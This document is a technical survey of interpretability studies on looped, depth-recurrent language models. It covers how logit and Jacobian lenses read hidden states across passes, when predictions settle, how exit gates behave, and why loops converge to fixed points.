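| Measure | average rank of the final prediction | average probability of the next token |
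| Last core layer | least readable | most readable |

Normalisation could account for part of the difference. If one team recorded the fourth layer before the core's final normalisation and the other recorded it after, their readouts would apply the learned weights a different number of times. This would change the ranks, but the change would have to be very large to explain why one team found noise at that layer and the other found it to be the best layer.

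The numbers 66 and 65 refer to the same layer, because Lu and colleagues count the embeddings as state 0. If either paper's numbering is off by one, Wang and Reid's peak belongs to a layer that Lu and colleagues could read. Wang and Reid's numbering may contain this error, because their formula makes 66 and 67 the coda layers, but they describe 66 as the state that goes to the output matrix. Renumbering can't settle the conflict, however, because it would move the peak without changing how readable the layers are overall. Lu and colleagues found one layer in four almost unreadable, whereas Wang and Reid report that the top token was correct at 15 to 25 percent of positions throughout the looped layers from the fourth pass on.

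The prompts and positions differ more. Much of a chat reply is easy to predict, such as the second half of a long word or the "of" in "a variety of". Lu and colleagues looked only at the position where Huginn was about to give the answer to a sum, and it usually got the answer wrong. The fourth layer might be readable at the easy positions in a chat reply but not at the one they studied.

The two measures can also give conflicting results for the same layer. Suppose a state gives the right token a probability of 0.4 at one position in ten and ranks it in the thousands everywhere else. Its average probability is about 0.04, near the top of Wang and Reid's range, but its average rank is very poor. Differences in positions and measures therefore seem the most likely cause, and normalisation is the next thing to check. Applying both measures to both sets of prompts would test this directly.

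### When the top token stops changing

Olszowiec and colleagues read the states of eight models only at the end of each pass, using each model's own output path. They tested Huginn, Parcae, a retrofitted OLMo 2, and both sizes of Ouro in base and "Thinking" versions, the latter with further training on reasoning. The eighth model was LoopUS, which other researchers made by converting the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 into a looped model that runs for up to 20 passes.

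For each token, they placed the decision at the first pass after which the top prediction never changed. If the top predictions over six passes are cat, dog, cat, cat, cat, cat, the decision comes at pass 3, although "cat" was also the top prediction at pass 1.

In six of the eight models, 76 to 89 percent of the tokens in the model's answers had reached their final prediction at pass 1, averaged over four sets of prompts. At least 90 percent had done so by pass 5, and usually by pass 2 or 3. LoopUS began at 33 percent and reached 96 percent at pass 2. Huginn also began at 33 percent but needed 8 to 11 of its 16 passes to reach 90 percent. Its top prediction changed 1.4 to 1.7 times per token, more often than in any other model.

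Comparing models by pass number alone exaggerates how slow Huginn is relative to the rest, because one pass covers very different numbers of layers in the unrolled stack. By the end of pass 1, counting the prelude and coda, Huginn has executed 8 layers, the retrofitted OLMo 14, Parcae 24 and the larger Ouro 48. Huginn takes 8 to 11 passes to execute 36 to 48 layers. Depth isn't the whole explanation, since LoopUS executes 28 layers on its first pass and still decides only a third of its tokens there.

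Harder problems did not generally make the models settle on a prediction later. In every model, the average number of changes in the top prediction per token differed by less than 0.08 between the easiest and hardest of five levels of competition mathematics. The exception was Huginn on simple arithmetic, where changes rose from 1.3 to 1.7 per token as the numbers grew from one digit to three.

The method favours early decisions because Olszowiec and colleagues let each model write its answer with all its passes, then measured every pass on that finished text. The pass 1 prediction for the fiftieth token is therefore based on 49 tokens written with all the passes. A model restricted to one pass would have had to write those tokens itself.

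The models' exit gates signalled a stop much later than the top predicted token became final. In the four Ouro models, the top token was final after 1.4 to 1.8 passes on average, but the gate signalled a stop only after 4.7 to 5.9 of the six passes the researchers ran. On average in LoopUS, the top token was final at pass 2 and the gate signalled a stop at pass 18.7.

Part of this delay depends on how one reads the gate. Olszowiec and colleagues waited until its stopping probability stayed above 0.5, whereas Ouro's own rule adds up the exit probabilities of the passes so far. Wang and Reid found that the gate of the larger Ouro model assigned average exit probabilities of 0.03, 0.14, 0.34 and 0.49 to its four passes. The sum reaches 0.51 at pass 3, so Ouro's rule would stop there with a threshold of 0.5. But the probability of stopping at pass 3, given that the loop has not already stopped,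 is only about 0.41, which is too low to count as a stopping signal under Olszowiec and colleagues' rule.

### Which pass predicts best

An early decision can be wrong. To measure accuracy, Olszowiec and colleagues used the tokens of the prompt, where the true next token is known. They also measured calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy. A model that is 80 percent confident in predictions that prove right 60 percent of the time has an error of 20 points. All figures below are percentages or percentage points, averaged over five sets of prompts:

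| Model | Passes run | Accuracy at first / best / last pass | Calibration error at first / last pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro 1.4B | 6 | 53.4 / 60.5 / 58.0 | 18.1 / 8.7 |
| Ouro 1.4B Thinking | 6 | 48.4 / 50.5 / 46.3 | 13.2 / 18.1 |
| Ouro 2.6B | 6 | 56.1 / 60.4 / 60.2 | 16.4 / 8.0 |
| Ouro 2.6B Thinking | 6 | 47.6 / 48.6 / 45.2 | 13.6 / 21.3 |
| LoopUS | 20 | 24.0 / 42.1 / 42.0 | 37.5 / 9.6 |
| Parcae 1.3B | 8 | 36.8 / 40.4 / 40.2 | 5.4 / 6.0 |
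| Huginn | 16 | 45.4 / 62.2 / 62.0 | 11.7 / 7.9 |
| Retrofitted OLMo 2 | 16 | 43.7 / 45.5 / 45.3 | 8.6 / 8.3 |

The base Ouro models did best at pass 3 or 4. They were trained with four passes, and running two more made the smaller model clearly worse. Huginn gained more from looping than any model except LoopUS. It reached 95 percent of its improvement by passes 8 to 10 and then held steady. Between the first and last pass, its predictions changed from wrong to right on 19.1 percent of the prompt tokens and from right to wrong on 2.5 percent.

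By the last pass, the Thinking models had become less accurate and more overconfident, and they had changed more first guesses from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Their additional training taught them to write solutions, but this test measures how well they predict the wording of someone else's question, so the results don't show that extra passes harm their reasoning.

For 3 to 11 percent of prompt tokens, the last pass predicted wrongly even though an earlier pass had been right. A majority vote over all the passes never beat the best single pass, so recovering the lost predictions would require a way to tell which pass to trust.

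### What an early top token leaves open

Even when the top token is final after one pass, later passes can still change the probabilities. For example, a token might lead from pass 1 onward while its probability rises from 0.4 after pass 1 to 0.9 after pass 4. Sampling from these probabilities would pick a different token 60 percent of the time after pass 1 but only 10 percent after pass 4. In the six models where the top token became final early, 73 to 88 percent of the total change in the probabilities came after that point. The figure was 46 percent for Huginn and 35 percent for LoopUS.

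*Prediction Dynamics in Depth-Recurrent Language Models* (Luo and Yu, 2026) explains how scores can change a lot without changing which one is highest. All the scores may rise or fall together, which preserves their order. Removing this common movement reduced the size of Huginn's pass-to-pass score changes by about 45 percent. The highest score may also increase its lead, or a much lower score may rise without catching up. If A, B and C score 5, 3 and 0, and C gains 4 points, A still has the highest score, even though the change was twice the gap between A and B.

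A stable answer is not necessarily correct either. Luo and Yu compared Huginn's answers at different passes with its answers at pass 32 on 128 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Between pass 4 and pass 32, the model corrected 24 wrong answers, changed 7 right answers to wrong ones, and replaced 30 wrong answers with different wrong ones. Between pass 16 and pass 32, it corrected 4 answers and made 6 right ones wrong. On ARC, a set of school science questions, 103 of 128 answers changed between pass 1 and pass 32, while the number of correct answers fell by one. Huginn got only 27 of those questions right at pass 32, no better than guessing among four options, so many of the changes were probably from one guess to another.

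The readout also covers only one position at a time. A late pass could leave the current prediction unchanged but store keys and values that the model uses ten words later, and no lens on the current token's prediction would detect that.

A decision can also be identified only after the loop ends, because it depends on the top token never changing again. Even if a model decides 89 percent of its tokens at pass 1, 11 tokens in a 100-token answer will still change, and one of them may be the digit that determines whether the answer is correct.

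A more direct test is to run the model with fewer passes and let it write the whole answer, so that early mistakes affect the rest. Olszowiec and colleagues did not do this, but Geiping and colleagues found that Huginn solves no GSM8K problems when it writes its solutions with only one pass per token. Yet about a third of Huginn's answer tokens are final after one pass.

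## Mapping a state to a later point in the stack

The logit lens skips every layer between a state and the output, so it works badly when those layers would change the state a lot. The Jacobian lens estimates their effect. It maps an early state to a later point in the stack, using the average effect that changes in the early state have there, and then converts the result into token scores. *Verbalizable representations form a global workspace in language models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduced the method for ordinary transformers, and Wang and Reid extended it to looped models by unrolling them.

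### A Jacobian and its average

A Jacobian is a table of the effects that small changes in one state have on a later one. Suppose the earlier state has two numbers, a and b, and the layers above it compute two new ones:

p = a × b

q = a + 2b

If b is 1, raising a by 0.01 raises p by 0.01. If b is −1, the same change lowers p by 0.01. The effect of a on p is therefore +1 in one prompt and −1 in the other, and the average is 0:

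| Effect per unit of change | Prompt with a = 1, b = 1 | Prompt with a = 1, b = −1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| a on p | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| b on p | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| a on q | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| b on q | +2 | +2 | +2 |

Huginn's state has 5,280 numbers per token, so a Jacobian between two of its states at one position has about 28 million entries.

The Jacobian lens averages over token positions as well as prompts. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) gives the full average, which covers a state's effect at its own position and at all later ones. The lens can therefore pick up information that the model is storing for later words, which a readout of the current prediction would miss.

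If J is the average Jacobian from the layer of state h to the target layer, the token scores are

z = U · Norm(J · h)

where U is the output matrix, as before. Replacing J with a map that leaves h unchanged gives the logit lens. Unlike the tuned lens's trained map, J comes from the model's own derivatives, so when it fails to carry something, the failure may reveal how the model is built.

The table shows how the average map can go wrong. For a state with a = 5 and b = 1, the true later state is p = 5 and q = 7, but the average map gives p = 1 and q = 7. The map has lost the influence of a on p, although a affects p in both prompts.

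### Using small changes to map a whole state

A Jacobian describes small changes, yet the lens multiplies it by an entire state. Yan and colleagues offer a justification. If the states follow a Gaussian distribution, the bell curve in many dimensions, then the average Jacobian equals the slope of the best linear prediction of the later state from the earlier one:

E[J] = Cov(f(h), h) · Cov(h)⁻¹

Here f stands for the layers in between, E for the average, and Cov for covariance, which measures how quantities vary together. The right-hand side is the standard formula for the slope of a least-squares fit.

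Without the Gaussian assumption, the average Jacobian can differ from the slope of the best linear fit. For example, if f(h) = h³ and the states cluster tightly around −1 and +1, the average Jacobian is about 3, because the slope of h³ is 3 at both points. But the data lie near (−1, −1) and (1, 1), so the best straight line through them has a slope of about 1.

Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, object that hidden states in transformers are far from Gaussian, since a few of their values can be orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Yan and colleagues analyze the error from assuming Gaussian states, along with the error from treating curved functions as straight. In Qwen3-8B, an ordinary language model, they found that both errors shrink as the source layer gets closer to the target. The justification is therefore most convincing for maps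 between nearby layers.

### Why distant maps fade

Each layer between source and target can make an effect depend more on the prompt. Suppose each layer preserves the effect's sign in 80 percent of prompts and reverses it in 20 percent, independently of the other layers. The average effect across prompts is then 0.6 after one layer, 0.36 after two and 0.08 after five, even though its size is 1 in every prompt.

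Ostrow and colleagues show that the product of three factors determines how strongly a direction in the state survives the averaging: the average size of its effect, how consistent the effect is across later token positions, and how consistent it is across contexts. A weak but consistent effect can therefore survive the averaging better than a strong one that keeps changing sign. They also found that in four open models, the average Jacobian was quite unlike the individual Jacobians that went into it.

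They tested the role of context with small transformers that had to track hidden variables in artificial sequences. The sequences sometimes showed the opposite of a variable's value, and a separate signal marked each reversal. One variable was reversed half the time, another an eighth of the time, and a third never. Reversing a variable half the time should cancel its average effect. The lens ranked the three variables in the predicted order, but the variable reversed half the time had a much more consistent effect than the theory predicted, so the trained models processed it in a way that depended less on context.

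Wang and Reid found the same fading in Ouro. They measured the size of each map on a scale where a map that changes nothing scores 1. Maps from single prompts scored about 1.3 to 1.5 near their target, while average maps that spanned more than one pass scored 0.13 to 0.3. Qwen3.6-27B, an untied network in which each of the 64 layers has its own weights, showed a similar decline with distance, so the fading isn't specific to looping.

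### One target is not enough

Wang and Reid fitted lenses to the larger Ouro model with 4 passes, Huginn with 16, and Qwen3.6-27B as a baseline. They ran all three models on the same 1,000 passages of 128 tokens from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and left the first 16 positions of each passage out of the average. Huginn has 68 virtual layers, close to Qwen's 64, although Qwen has about eight times as many parameters.

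Wang and Reid first aimed every map at the final state, as one would for an ordinary model. With this target, the Ouro lens returned punctuation throughout the first three passes. For each model, they then fitted more lenses with different targets. Ouro's targets were the ends of its four passes, at virtual layers 47, 95, 143 and 191. Huginn's were at passes 4, 8, 12 and 16, and later at every pass. The new Ouro lenses showed meaningful words from pass 2 onwards, so the punctuation came from the choice of target and did not show that the early passes lacked meaningful content.

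One example prompt asked for a description of a big sports match without naming the sport. In the middle of Ouro's third pass, the lens for that pass gave "football" a probability of 0.50, compared with 0.02 from the logit lens. Qwen's Jacobian lens gave "football" 0.54 at layer 42, where the logit lens produced only fragments and punctuation. Huginn's Jacobian lens gave "excitement" 0.88 near the end of the loop, and the logit lens also ranked that word first, but at only 0.06. Wang and Reid picked these states as clear examples, so typical readouts are probably less sharp. The words also don't necessarily match what the model eventually writes, since Ouro went on to describe rugby.

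### Italy at the loop boundary

To test whether a map carries a particular concept, Wang and Reid used the riddle "Fact: The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is". The word "Italy" does not appear in it, but a model needs the concept to find the answer. They separately confirmed that the source and target states both represented Italy, then checked whether they could still recover the concept after mapping the source to the target.

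| Map | Layers spanned | Cosine similarity | Does Italy survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, middle layers to target | 39 | 0.19 | yes |
| Ouro, middle of a pass to the end of the same pass | 11–23 | 0.3–0.5 | yes |
| Ouro, middle of pass 2 to middle of pass 3 | 32–60 | 0.31–0.45 | no |

The similarity column compares the directions of whole states, with 1 meaning the same direction. The map across Ouro's loop boundary scored higher on this measure than Qwen's map but did not preserve the concept of Italy. Italy was about a tenth as strong in the mapped state as in the real one, no better than for control concepts, while the state as a whole kept 27 to 46 percent of its size. Overall similarity is therefore a poor guide to whether a map carries a given concept.

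Wang and Reid attribute the loss to Ouro's training, which applies the output matrix at the end of every pass. They argue that each pass has to convert its results into a form that resembles output tokens, and that the next pass converts them back into its own internal form. An average linear map cannot capture this double conversion.

The states at the ends of Ouro's passes resemble output tokens. Wang and Reid applied the logit lens to these states and used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical, to compare the results with the final prediction. The divergence was 1.7 after pass 1, 0.5 after pass 2 and 0.1 after pass 3, but 0.8 one layer before the end of pass 4. The state at the end of pass 3 was therefore easier to read than the state 47 layers later, as we would expect if training made only the ends of passes readable.

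The evidence that the boundary itself causes the loss is weaker. Ouro's successful maps were much shorter than its failed ones, so distance could explain part of the difference. The only successful long map comes from Qwen, a different and much larger model. The failed maps also end in the middle of a pass, while Ouro's successful ones end where training made the state readable. A map of 32 to 40 layers within a single Ouro pass would be a better comparison, and testing more concepts than Italy would also help.

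Wang and Reid's claim that the boundary destroys the content needs qualifying. Ouro has no input injection, so everything that pass 3 uses to represent Italy must come through the state at the end of pass 2. Either Italy crosses in a different form, or pass 3 recomputes it from other information in the state, such as the word "boot". The lens shows only that the average linear map doesn't carry Italy across the boundary. Wang and Reid's interventions, which alter one pass and check whether later ones restore the original answer, give stronger evidence that Ouro recomputes some content.

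### Huginn's short maps and lasting content

In Huginn, a map can carry readable content for only about two passes, or eight virtual layers. Wang and Reid gave the model the prompt "Fact: The capital city of the country famous for sushi is" and looked for Tokyo through each lens. It ranked first in these places:

| Target of the lens | Passes where Tokyo ranked first |
|---|---|
| End of pass 4 | 2–3 |
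| End of pass 8 | 7 |
| End of pass 12 | 10–11 |
| Final state | 14–15 |

Together, the four lenses show that Tokyo is already readable at pass 2 or 3 and again at each later stage. The last lens alone would make it seem to appear near the end of the loop. Wang and Reid conclude that the content stays in the state through all 16 passes, and the lenses they later added at every other pass support this.

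When Wang and Reid cut off the input injection, the answer, Tokyo, soon disappeared. Huginn therefore seems to keep rebuilding it from the prompt, so the readable state doesn't necessarily store information.

Input injection also affects the size of the maps. Maps that start in the middle of the loop shrink below 0.06 within four or five passes. Maps that start at the second prelude layer stay between 0.54 and 0.77 however far away the target is, because the prelude's output, h₂, feeds directly into every pass.

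Wang and Reid use Huginn as evidence that looping alone doesn't destroy content at a boundary. This supports their explanation for Ouro, since Huginn's training doesn't apply the output path after every pass. But Huginn also has input injection, which Ouro lacks, and this could keep content readable even if each boundary disrupted it. Separating the two explanations would require training otherwise identical models with and without injection, and with and without a loss at every pass.

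The readouts also conflict with an earlier result. The intermediate targets are outputs of Huginn's fourth core layer, and these outputs looked like noise when Lu and colleagues applied the output matrix without the coda. Wang and Reid appear to leave out the coda too, yet they find Tokyo in the fourth layer's output. This suggests that the layer is readable on at least some prompts.

### Splitting a long map in two

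We can also make a long map from two shorter ones. Let B be the Jacobian from an early state to a cut somewhere in the stack, and A the Jacobian from the cut to a later state. For one prompt, with all token positions included, the chain rule of calculus says that the whole Jacobian is AB. (In Huginn this applies to changes inside the loop, since a change in the prelude also reaches later passes by injection.)

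This rule can fail for averaged maps. Suppose A and B are both +1 for one prompt and both −1 for another. Their product is +1 each time, so E[AB] = 1. But E[A] and E[B] are both 0, so E[A]E[B] = 0. Multiplying the average maps loses the effect because A and B change sign together from one prompt to the other.

Wang and Reid compared the two results for each model using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two maps are the same apart from their size:

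| Model | Cut | Similarity of E[AB] and E[A]E[B] |
|---|---|---|
| Ouro 2.6B | ends of passes 2 and 3 | 0.94–1.00 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | layer 24 | 0.69–0.95 |
| Huginn | ends of passes 8 and 12 | 0.25–0.84 |

In Qwen and Huginn, the similarity was higher when the source was closer to the cut. Ouro's maps split almost perfectly at any distance. Wang and Reid see this as further evidence that each Ouro pass ends in a self-contained summary, which breaks the link between how the passes on either side process a particular prompt. In Huginn, which has no such summary, the two halves of a map stay strongly linked.

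The high figure for Ouro means that the direct map and the product agree closely, not that they preserve more content. Both can still lose Italy. The measure also doesn't show whether the state at the cut contains enough information to continue the computation. In Qwen, the full state at layer 24 determines everything above it, yet the direct average map and the product agree less closely there than in Ouro.

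Because of this difference, researchers can fit a lens for each Ouro pass separately, which takes less memory, and multiply the maps to cover longer distances. For Huginn, they have to fit each long map from end to end.

### How target spacing can create a trend

Because Huginn's maps reach only about two passes, the spacing of the targets affects any count taken along the stack. Wang and Reid ran into this problem when they asked each model "I'm thinking of the largest land animal. What do they eat?" They recorded the lens's eight highest-ranked tokens at each virtual layer and token position, then counted how many were words related to the question and answer.

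With the original four Huginn lenses, there were 638 such slots, and the number rose steadily with depth. Later states were closer to the targets of the lenses used to read them, which made their content easier to recover, so the rise does not necessarily mean that content built up from pass to pass. There were also 32 virtual layers with no relevant words, but this does not establish that Huginn had not yet represented an elephant or its food.

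Wang and Reid then added lenses so that every pass had its own target. The total increased to 1,622 slots, no layer was empty, and the steady rise disappeared. The count was 21 in the first pass, stayed between 86 and 108 per pass through the middle of the loop, and jumped to 343 at the coda. Both counts used the same model states and prompt, so the apparent build-up came entirely from the lenses.

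A smaller version of the artefact remains even with a target at every pass. The count rises over the four layers of each pass and drops at the start of the next, because the later layers are closer to the target. Researchers should therefore compare passes using states at the same distance from their targets.

As a check, Wang and Reid repeated the count with a different method, which rebuilds each state from a small set of token directions and counts the tokens used. This gave the same shape, with 5 slots in the first pass, 31 to 44 in the middle and 92 at the coda. But the two methods often chose different tokens. Their choices at a given state overlapped by only 7 to 24 percent on average across the three models, so the overall shape is more reliable than any single word in a readout.

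### Content the lens cannot show

The Jacobian lens measures influence, so it misses content that does not affect what the model writes next. In the example with a and b, a third number that changed neither p nor q would have a column of zeros in the Jacobian, so the lens would give the same readout whatever that number was.

Wang and Reid think this explains two poor results that all three models share. In one test, they named a category and asked the model to think of a member of it. The expected concept was no easier to read than unrelated ones, and asking for it made no difference. In the other, the models had to remember lists of words, and the lens recovered an average of 0.7 words in Qwen, 1.8 in Huginn and 2.4 in Ouro. Gurnee and colleagues had reported about 25. Wang and Reid's second method roughly doubled the counts without any change to the models, so the counts depend more on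 the method than on what the models remember. A word that isn't recovered may be absent from the state or present but unused.

J is an average over Wikipedia passages, and it stays the same whatever prompt the model is reading. An idle concept could therefore still be visible if its direction usually affects the output, and an active concept would be invisible if its direction had no consistent effect in those passages. Wang and Reid's description of the blind spot, that the lens maps content to nearly zero if it isn't influencing the next token at that moment, is a little too simple.

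Some results fit this narrower description better. When Ouro was told to focus on a topic, the topic appeared among the lens's top five tokens in 77 percent of cases, compared with 39 percent in the control condition and 26 percent when Ouro was told to suppress it. Similarly, when Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude, Anthropic's model, to concentrate on one subject while solving an unrelated problem, the lens showed the subject even though the answer didn't depend on it.

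In practice, the lens also covers a limited stretch of future text. Yan and colleagues measured how strongly each position affects each later one and found that a small minority of pairs accounted for most of the total effect. Many of these pairs matched a position with itself or a close neighbour, especially in later layers. The rest involved a few positions that affected many later ones or drew on many earlier ones. The lens recovered correct intermediate concepts better when it was fitted with only the strongest 10 to 20 percent of positions. A fact that matters only fifty words later may therefore have little weight in the average, even though the definition includes it.

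### Do harder questions need more passes?

Wang and Reid also used their lenses to find the pass at which an answer, or a concept needed for it, became readable. When Ouro was asked for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, Paris was the top token by the end of pass 1. For the boot riddle, pass 1 gave only literal words such as "boots" and "footwear", and Italy appeared in pass 2. For 47 + 38, the end of pass 2 gave "eighty", but the answer didn't settle in the middle layers until pass 4.

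Huginn showed a similar order. Tokyo was readable from pass 2. For a question about the currency of the Eiffel Tower's country, "French" was readable by pass 3. In the boot riddle, Italy appeared late and only weakly. Wang and Reid conclude from these examples that harder tasks settle later in both models.

Olszowiec and colleagues reached a different conclusion using 270 competition problems from MATH, which are rated from 1 to 5 for difficulty. The number of changes in the top token barely varied with difficulty. They also checked whether the hidden state settled, meaning that its last few steps were on average less than a quarter as long as its first few. The share of tokens whose state settled differed by less than 3 percentage points between the easiest and hardest problems in all eight models. The pass where the exit gate signalled most strongly moved by less than a tenth of a pass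 in the smaller base Ouro model and didn't move at all in the other Ouro models.

| | Wang and Reid | Olszowiec and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | a few facts, riddles and sums | 270 competition problems |
| Difficulty | judged from the type of question | graded from 1 to 5 |
| What they followed | one chosen concept or answer | all tokens in the written answers |
| Measure | when the concept becomes readable | changes in the top token and in the size of steps |

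These results can both be right. A written solution contains many easy tokens, such as "the", "=" and digits copied from the previous line. If five tokens in a 300-token solution to a hard problem each needed one extra change of prediction, the average would rise by only about 0.02 changes per token, well within the variation of 0.08 that Olszowiec and colleagues found. Writing out the solution also divides a hard problem into smaller steps, so a level 5 problem may contain more steps without any single token being harder.

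Wang and Reid, by contrast, use too few questions to separate difficulty from the type of question. An arithmetic answer might settle later than a capital city because the model handles numbers differently. Huginn also got a related question wrong. Asked what currency the boot-shaped country used before 2002, it answered the euro, and Italy hardly appeared in its readouts at any pass. When a concept appears late and weakly, the model may be failing rather than needing more time.

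Natural text makes this hard to study because nobody knows in advance how difficult each token is. Moosa, Lohit and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Dynamic Compute Allocation in Recurrent Transformers*, therefore trained small looped models on artificial tasks of known complexity. A separate component chose the number of passes for each token, and the training loss penalized extra passes. The models learned to use more passes on more complex inputs without complexity labels. On inputs larger than those in training, they used additional passes but still failed, so the extra passes did not mean they had learned a general method.

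Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026), in *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers*, found that a model can also become sensitive to difficulty without learning when to stop. They trained small models for six passes on arithmetic expressions with up to ten operations, applying a loss with a fixed weight at every pass. The models' progress from pass to pass reflected the difficulty of the expression, and a simple confidence threshold often worked as well as a trained gate for deciding when to stop. These experiments show that looped models can link passes to difficulty when trained on a task that rewards it, but not that Ouro or Huginn learned to do so from general text.

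Zhu and colleagues describe Ouro as able to adjust its number of passes to the complexity of the input through an exit gate, but the gate hardly responded to the difficulty levels in MATH. When Geiping and colleagues let Huginn stop early, it took about 3.5 more passes on average for questions about moral scenarios than for high school mathematics. The number of passes therefore varies with the subject, but not obviously with difficulty. A reply about a moral dilemma may settle slowly just because it could continue in many ways.

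A better test would use problems of graded difficulty with known intermediate results and require the model to answer without writing out its steps. Researchers could record when each result becomes readable at the position just before the answer, using a lens target at every pass. Easy tokens would no longer dilute the average, and comparing problems of the same type would separate the effect of difficulty from that of subject matter.

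## How states move from pass to pass

A lens turns a state into words. We can also compare the states themselves and measure how far each pass moves them. If sᵢ is one token's hidden state at the end of pass i, its movement during that pass is

Δᵢ = sᵢ − sᵢ₋₁

The length of this vector, ‖Δᵢ‖, is the step size. A step of length 5 is a larger relative change for a state of length 10 than for one of length 1,000, so researchers often divide the step size by the length of the previous state. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) counts a token as converged once this relative step size stays below 2 percent for the rest of the run.

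The direction of movement matters too. The cosine of the angle between successive steps is

cos θᵢ = (Δᵢ · Δᵢ₋₁) / (‖Δᵢ‖ ‖Δᵢ₋₁‖)

The cosine between consecutive steps is 1 when the state keeps moving in the same direction, 0 when it turns at a right angle, and −1 when it reverses direction. At a fixed point, another pass leaves the state unchanged, so the step size is zero. Trained models usually get close to a fixed point without reaching it exactly.

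### A settled loop that keeps alternating

Suppose a core has two layers, each acting on a single number:

B₁(x) = 0.5x + 1

B₂(x) = 0.5x + 2

Starting from 0, the states are:

| Pass | After B₁ | After B₂ | Step size after B₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 3.125 | 0.625 |
| 3 | 2.563 | 3.281 | 0.156 |
| 4 | 2.641 | 3.320 | 0.039 |
| limit | 2.667 | 3.333 | 0 |

Each layer halves any difference between two inputs, so a full two-layer pass divides the step size by four. If we record only the end of each pass, the state settles at 3.33. In the unrolled stack, the state keeps alternating between 2.67 after the first layer and 3.33 after the second, although both values stay the same from one pass to the next.

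Suppose a lens outputs "yes" for any number above 3 and "no" otherwise. Once this model has settled, the lens alternates between "yes" and "no" at every layer. So readouts that swing on every pass, like those Lu and colleagues found in Huginn, can come from a model that has settled.

Blayney and colleagues prove that the same thing happens with any number of layers. If x is a fixed point of the whole pass, then B₂(B₁(x)) = x. Applying B₁ to both sides gives B₁(B₂(B₁(x))) = B₁(x), so B₁(x) is a fixed point of the pass that starts one layer later. The same argument applies to every layer in the core. These fixed points can all differ, in which case the state moves through them in the same order on every pass.

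### Which models settle

To look for such cycles, Blayney and colleagues ran four models for 128 passes on 256 GSM8K problems with their solutions. For each core layer, they measured the distance between its state on each pass and its state on pass 128. This distance is always zero at pass 128, so the evidence is in how early it falls. It fell quickly and stayed low in the retrofitted Llama, Huginn and the 770-million-parameter Parcae, but the states of Ouro 1.4B kept drifting.

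Ouro's step size also fell to a low level, but small steps don't guarantee a fixed point. For example, steps of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on shrink towards zero, yet their sum grows without limit.

*BeNice! Closing Looping's Inference-Memory Gap via KV-Sharing* (2026) gives separate evidence from 1,000 passages of 2,048 tokens each. In Huginn and four sizes of Parcae, the relative step size shrank over successive passes. The largest Parcae model (1.3 billion parameters) settled more slowly than the smaller ones.

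These averages hide large differences between tokens. Huang and colleagues found that Huginn's tokens converge after different numbers of passes, and that a later token can converge before an earlier one. A token's position in the text correlated only weakly with when it converged (rank correlation 0.14). In one of Geiping and colleagues' examples, the three identical dots of an ellipsis settled differently.

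In *Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers*, Logan (2026) trained a model of about 135 million parameters with an average of eight passes. The median token converged by pass 6, but about 10 percent were still changing at pass 8. Spaces and line breaks settled earliest and content words latest. Stopping each token once its output stabilised gave the same quality as running eight passes for every token, but used an average of 4.94 passes. Logan also trained a linear classifier to predict when to stop, but it saved almost no passes.

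### Why attention settles too

A layer's attention weights depend on the hidden states and on the layer's stored matrices. A looped model uses the same matrices on every pass, so the weights can change only if the states do. Blayney and colleagues turn this into a bound. With the best known constant for the softmax function, it is

‖Sₜ − Sₜ₋₁‖ ≤ (Bκ / √d) ‖Xₜ − Xₜ₋₁‖

Here Sₜ is the table of attention weights on pass t, and Xₜ is the layer's input at all token positions. B is the largest size that input can have, κ measures the size of the matrices that compare positions, and d is the length of the vectors being compared. Halving the change in the input halves the largest possible change in attention. An untied network has no such guarantee, because its next layer uses different matrices, so attention can change even if the state stays the same.

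Olszowiec and colleagues found that changes in attention tracked the size of the state's steps, with a correlation of 0.91 to 0.99 across their eight models. But stable attention doesn't imply that the state has settled, because the state can drift in directions that don't affect attention. In Ouro, for example, attention patterns stayed similar over eight passes although the states had not settled.

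Once a token's state has converged, its keys and values stop changing too, so convergence can be tested without measuring distances. Huang and colleagues kept only the keys and values from each earlier token's last pass and made every pass of later tokens use them, which should make little difference if the states have converged. They report that this barely affects Huginn's GSM8K score but makes Ouro's collapse, in line with the distance measurements.

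### What makes a loop settle

To separate the effect of design from that of training, Blayney and colleagues tested untrained 12-layer models with random weights, using the normalisation schemes of Huginn, Ouro and the retrofitted models. None of the models was stable without input injection. Adding it made most of them stable, but not those using Ouro's scheme. When the researchers increased the core to 16 layers, some models that combined injection with the retrofitted models' scheme oscillated instead of settling.

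A simplified version of the update helps explain the effect of injection:

xₜ₊₁ = A xₜ + B e + R(xₜ, e)

The matrix A determines how much of the old state carries over directly, B e is the contribution of the encoded prompt, and R contains everything nonlinear, including attention and the MLPs. If we leave out R and replace the matrices and vectors with single numbers, the update is xₜ₊₁ = a xₜ + b. With b = 1, the state settles at 2 if a = 0.5, but grows by 1 on every pass if a = 1.

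For a matrix A, the condition is that the spectral radius ρ(A) is below 1. The spectral radius is the largest absolute value among A's eigenvalues, and it sets the long-run rate at which repeated multiplication by A grows or shrinks a vector. When ρ(A) is 0.5, ten passes shrink the directly carried part of a state to about a thousandth of its original size.

Without injection, the residual connections copy the old state in full, so A is the identity matrix and ρ(A) is exactly 1. With injection, a learned matrix merges the old state with the prompt, and A is the half of that matrix that acts on the old state. If the entries of A start as random numbers with standard deviation σ, ρ(A) starts at about σ√D when D, the length of the state vector, is large. Xavier initialisation, a common choice, gives about 0.82, so these loops start on the stable side of 1.

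Blayney and colleagues measured these values after training:

| Model | ρ(A) |
|---|---|
| Huginn | 0.24 |
| Retrofitted TinyLlama | 0.45 |
| Retrofitted Llama 3.2 | 0.48 |
| Retrofitted OLMo 2 | 0.52 |

They warn that the formula doesn't hold for Huginn or Ouro, because both normalise the running sum itself. Huginn's value of 0.24 is therefore weak evidence about why the model settles.

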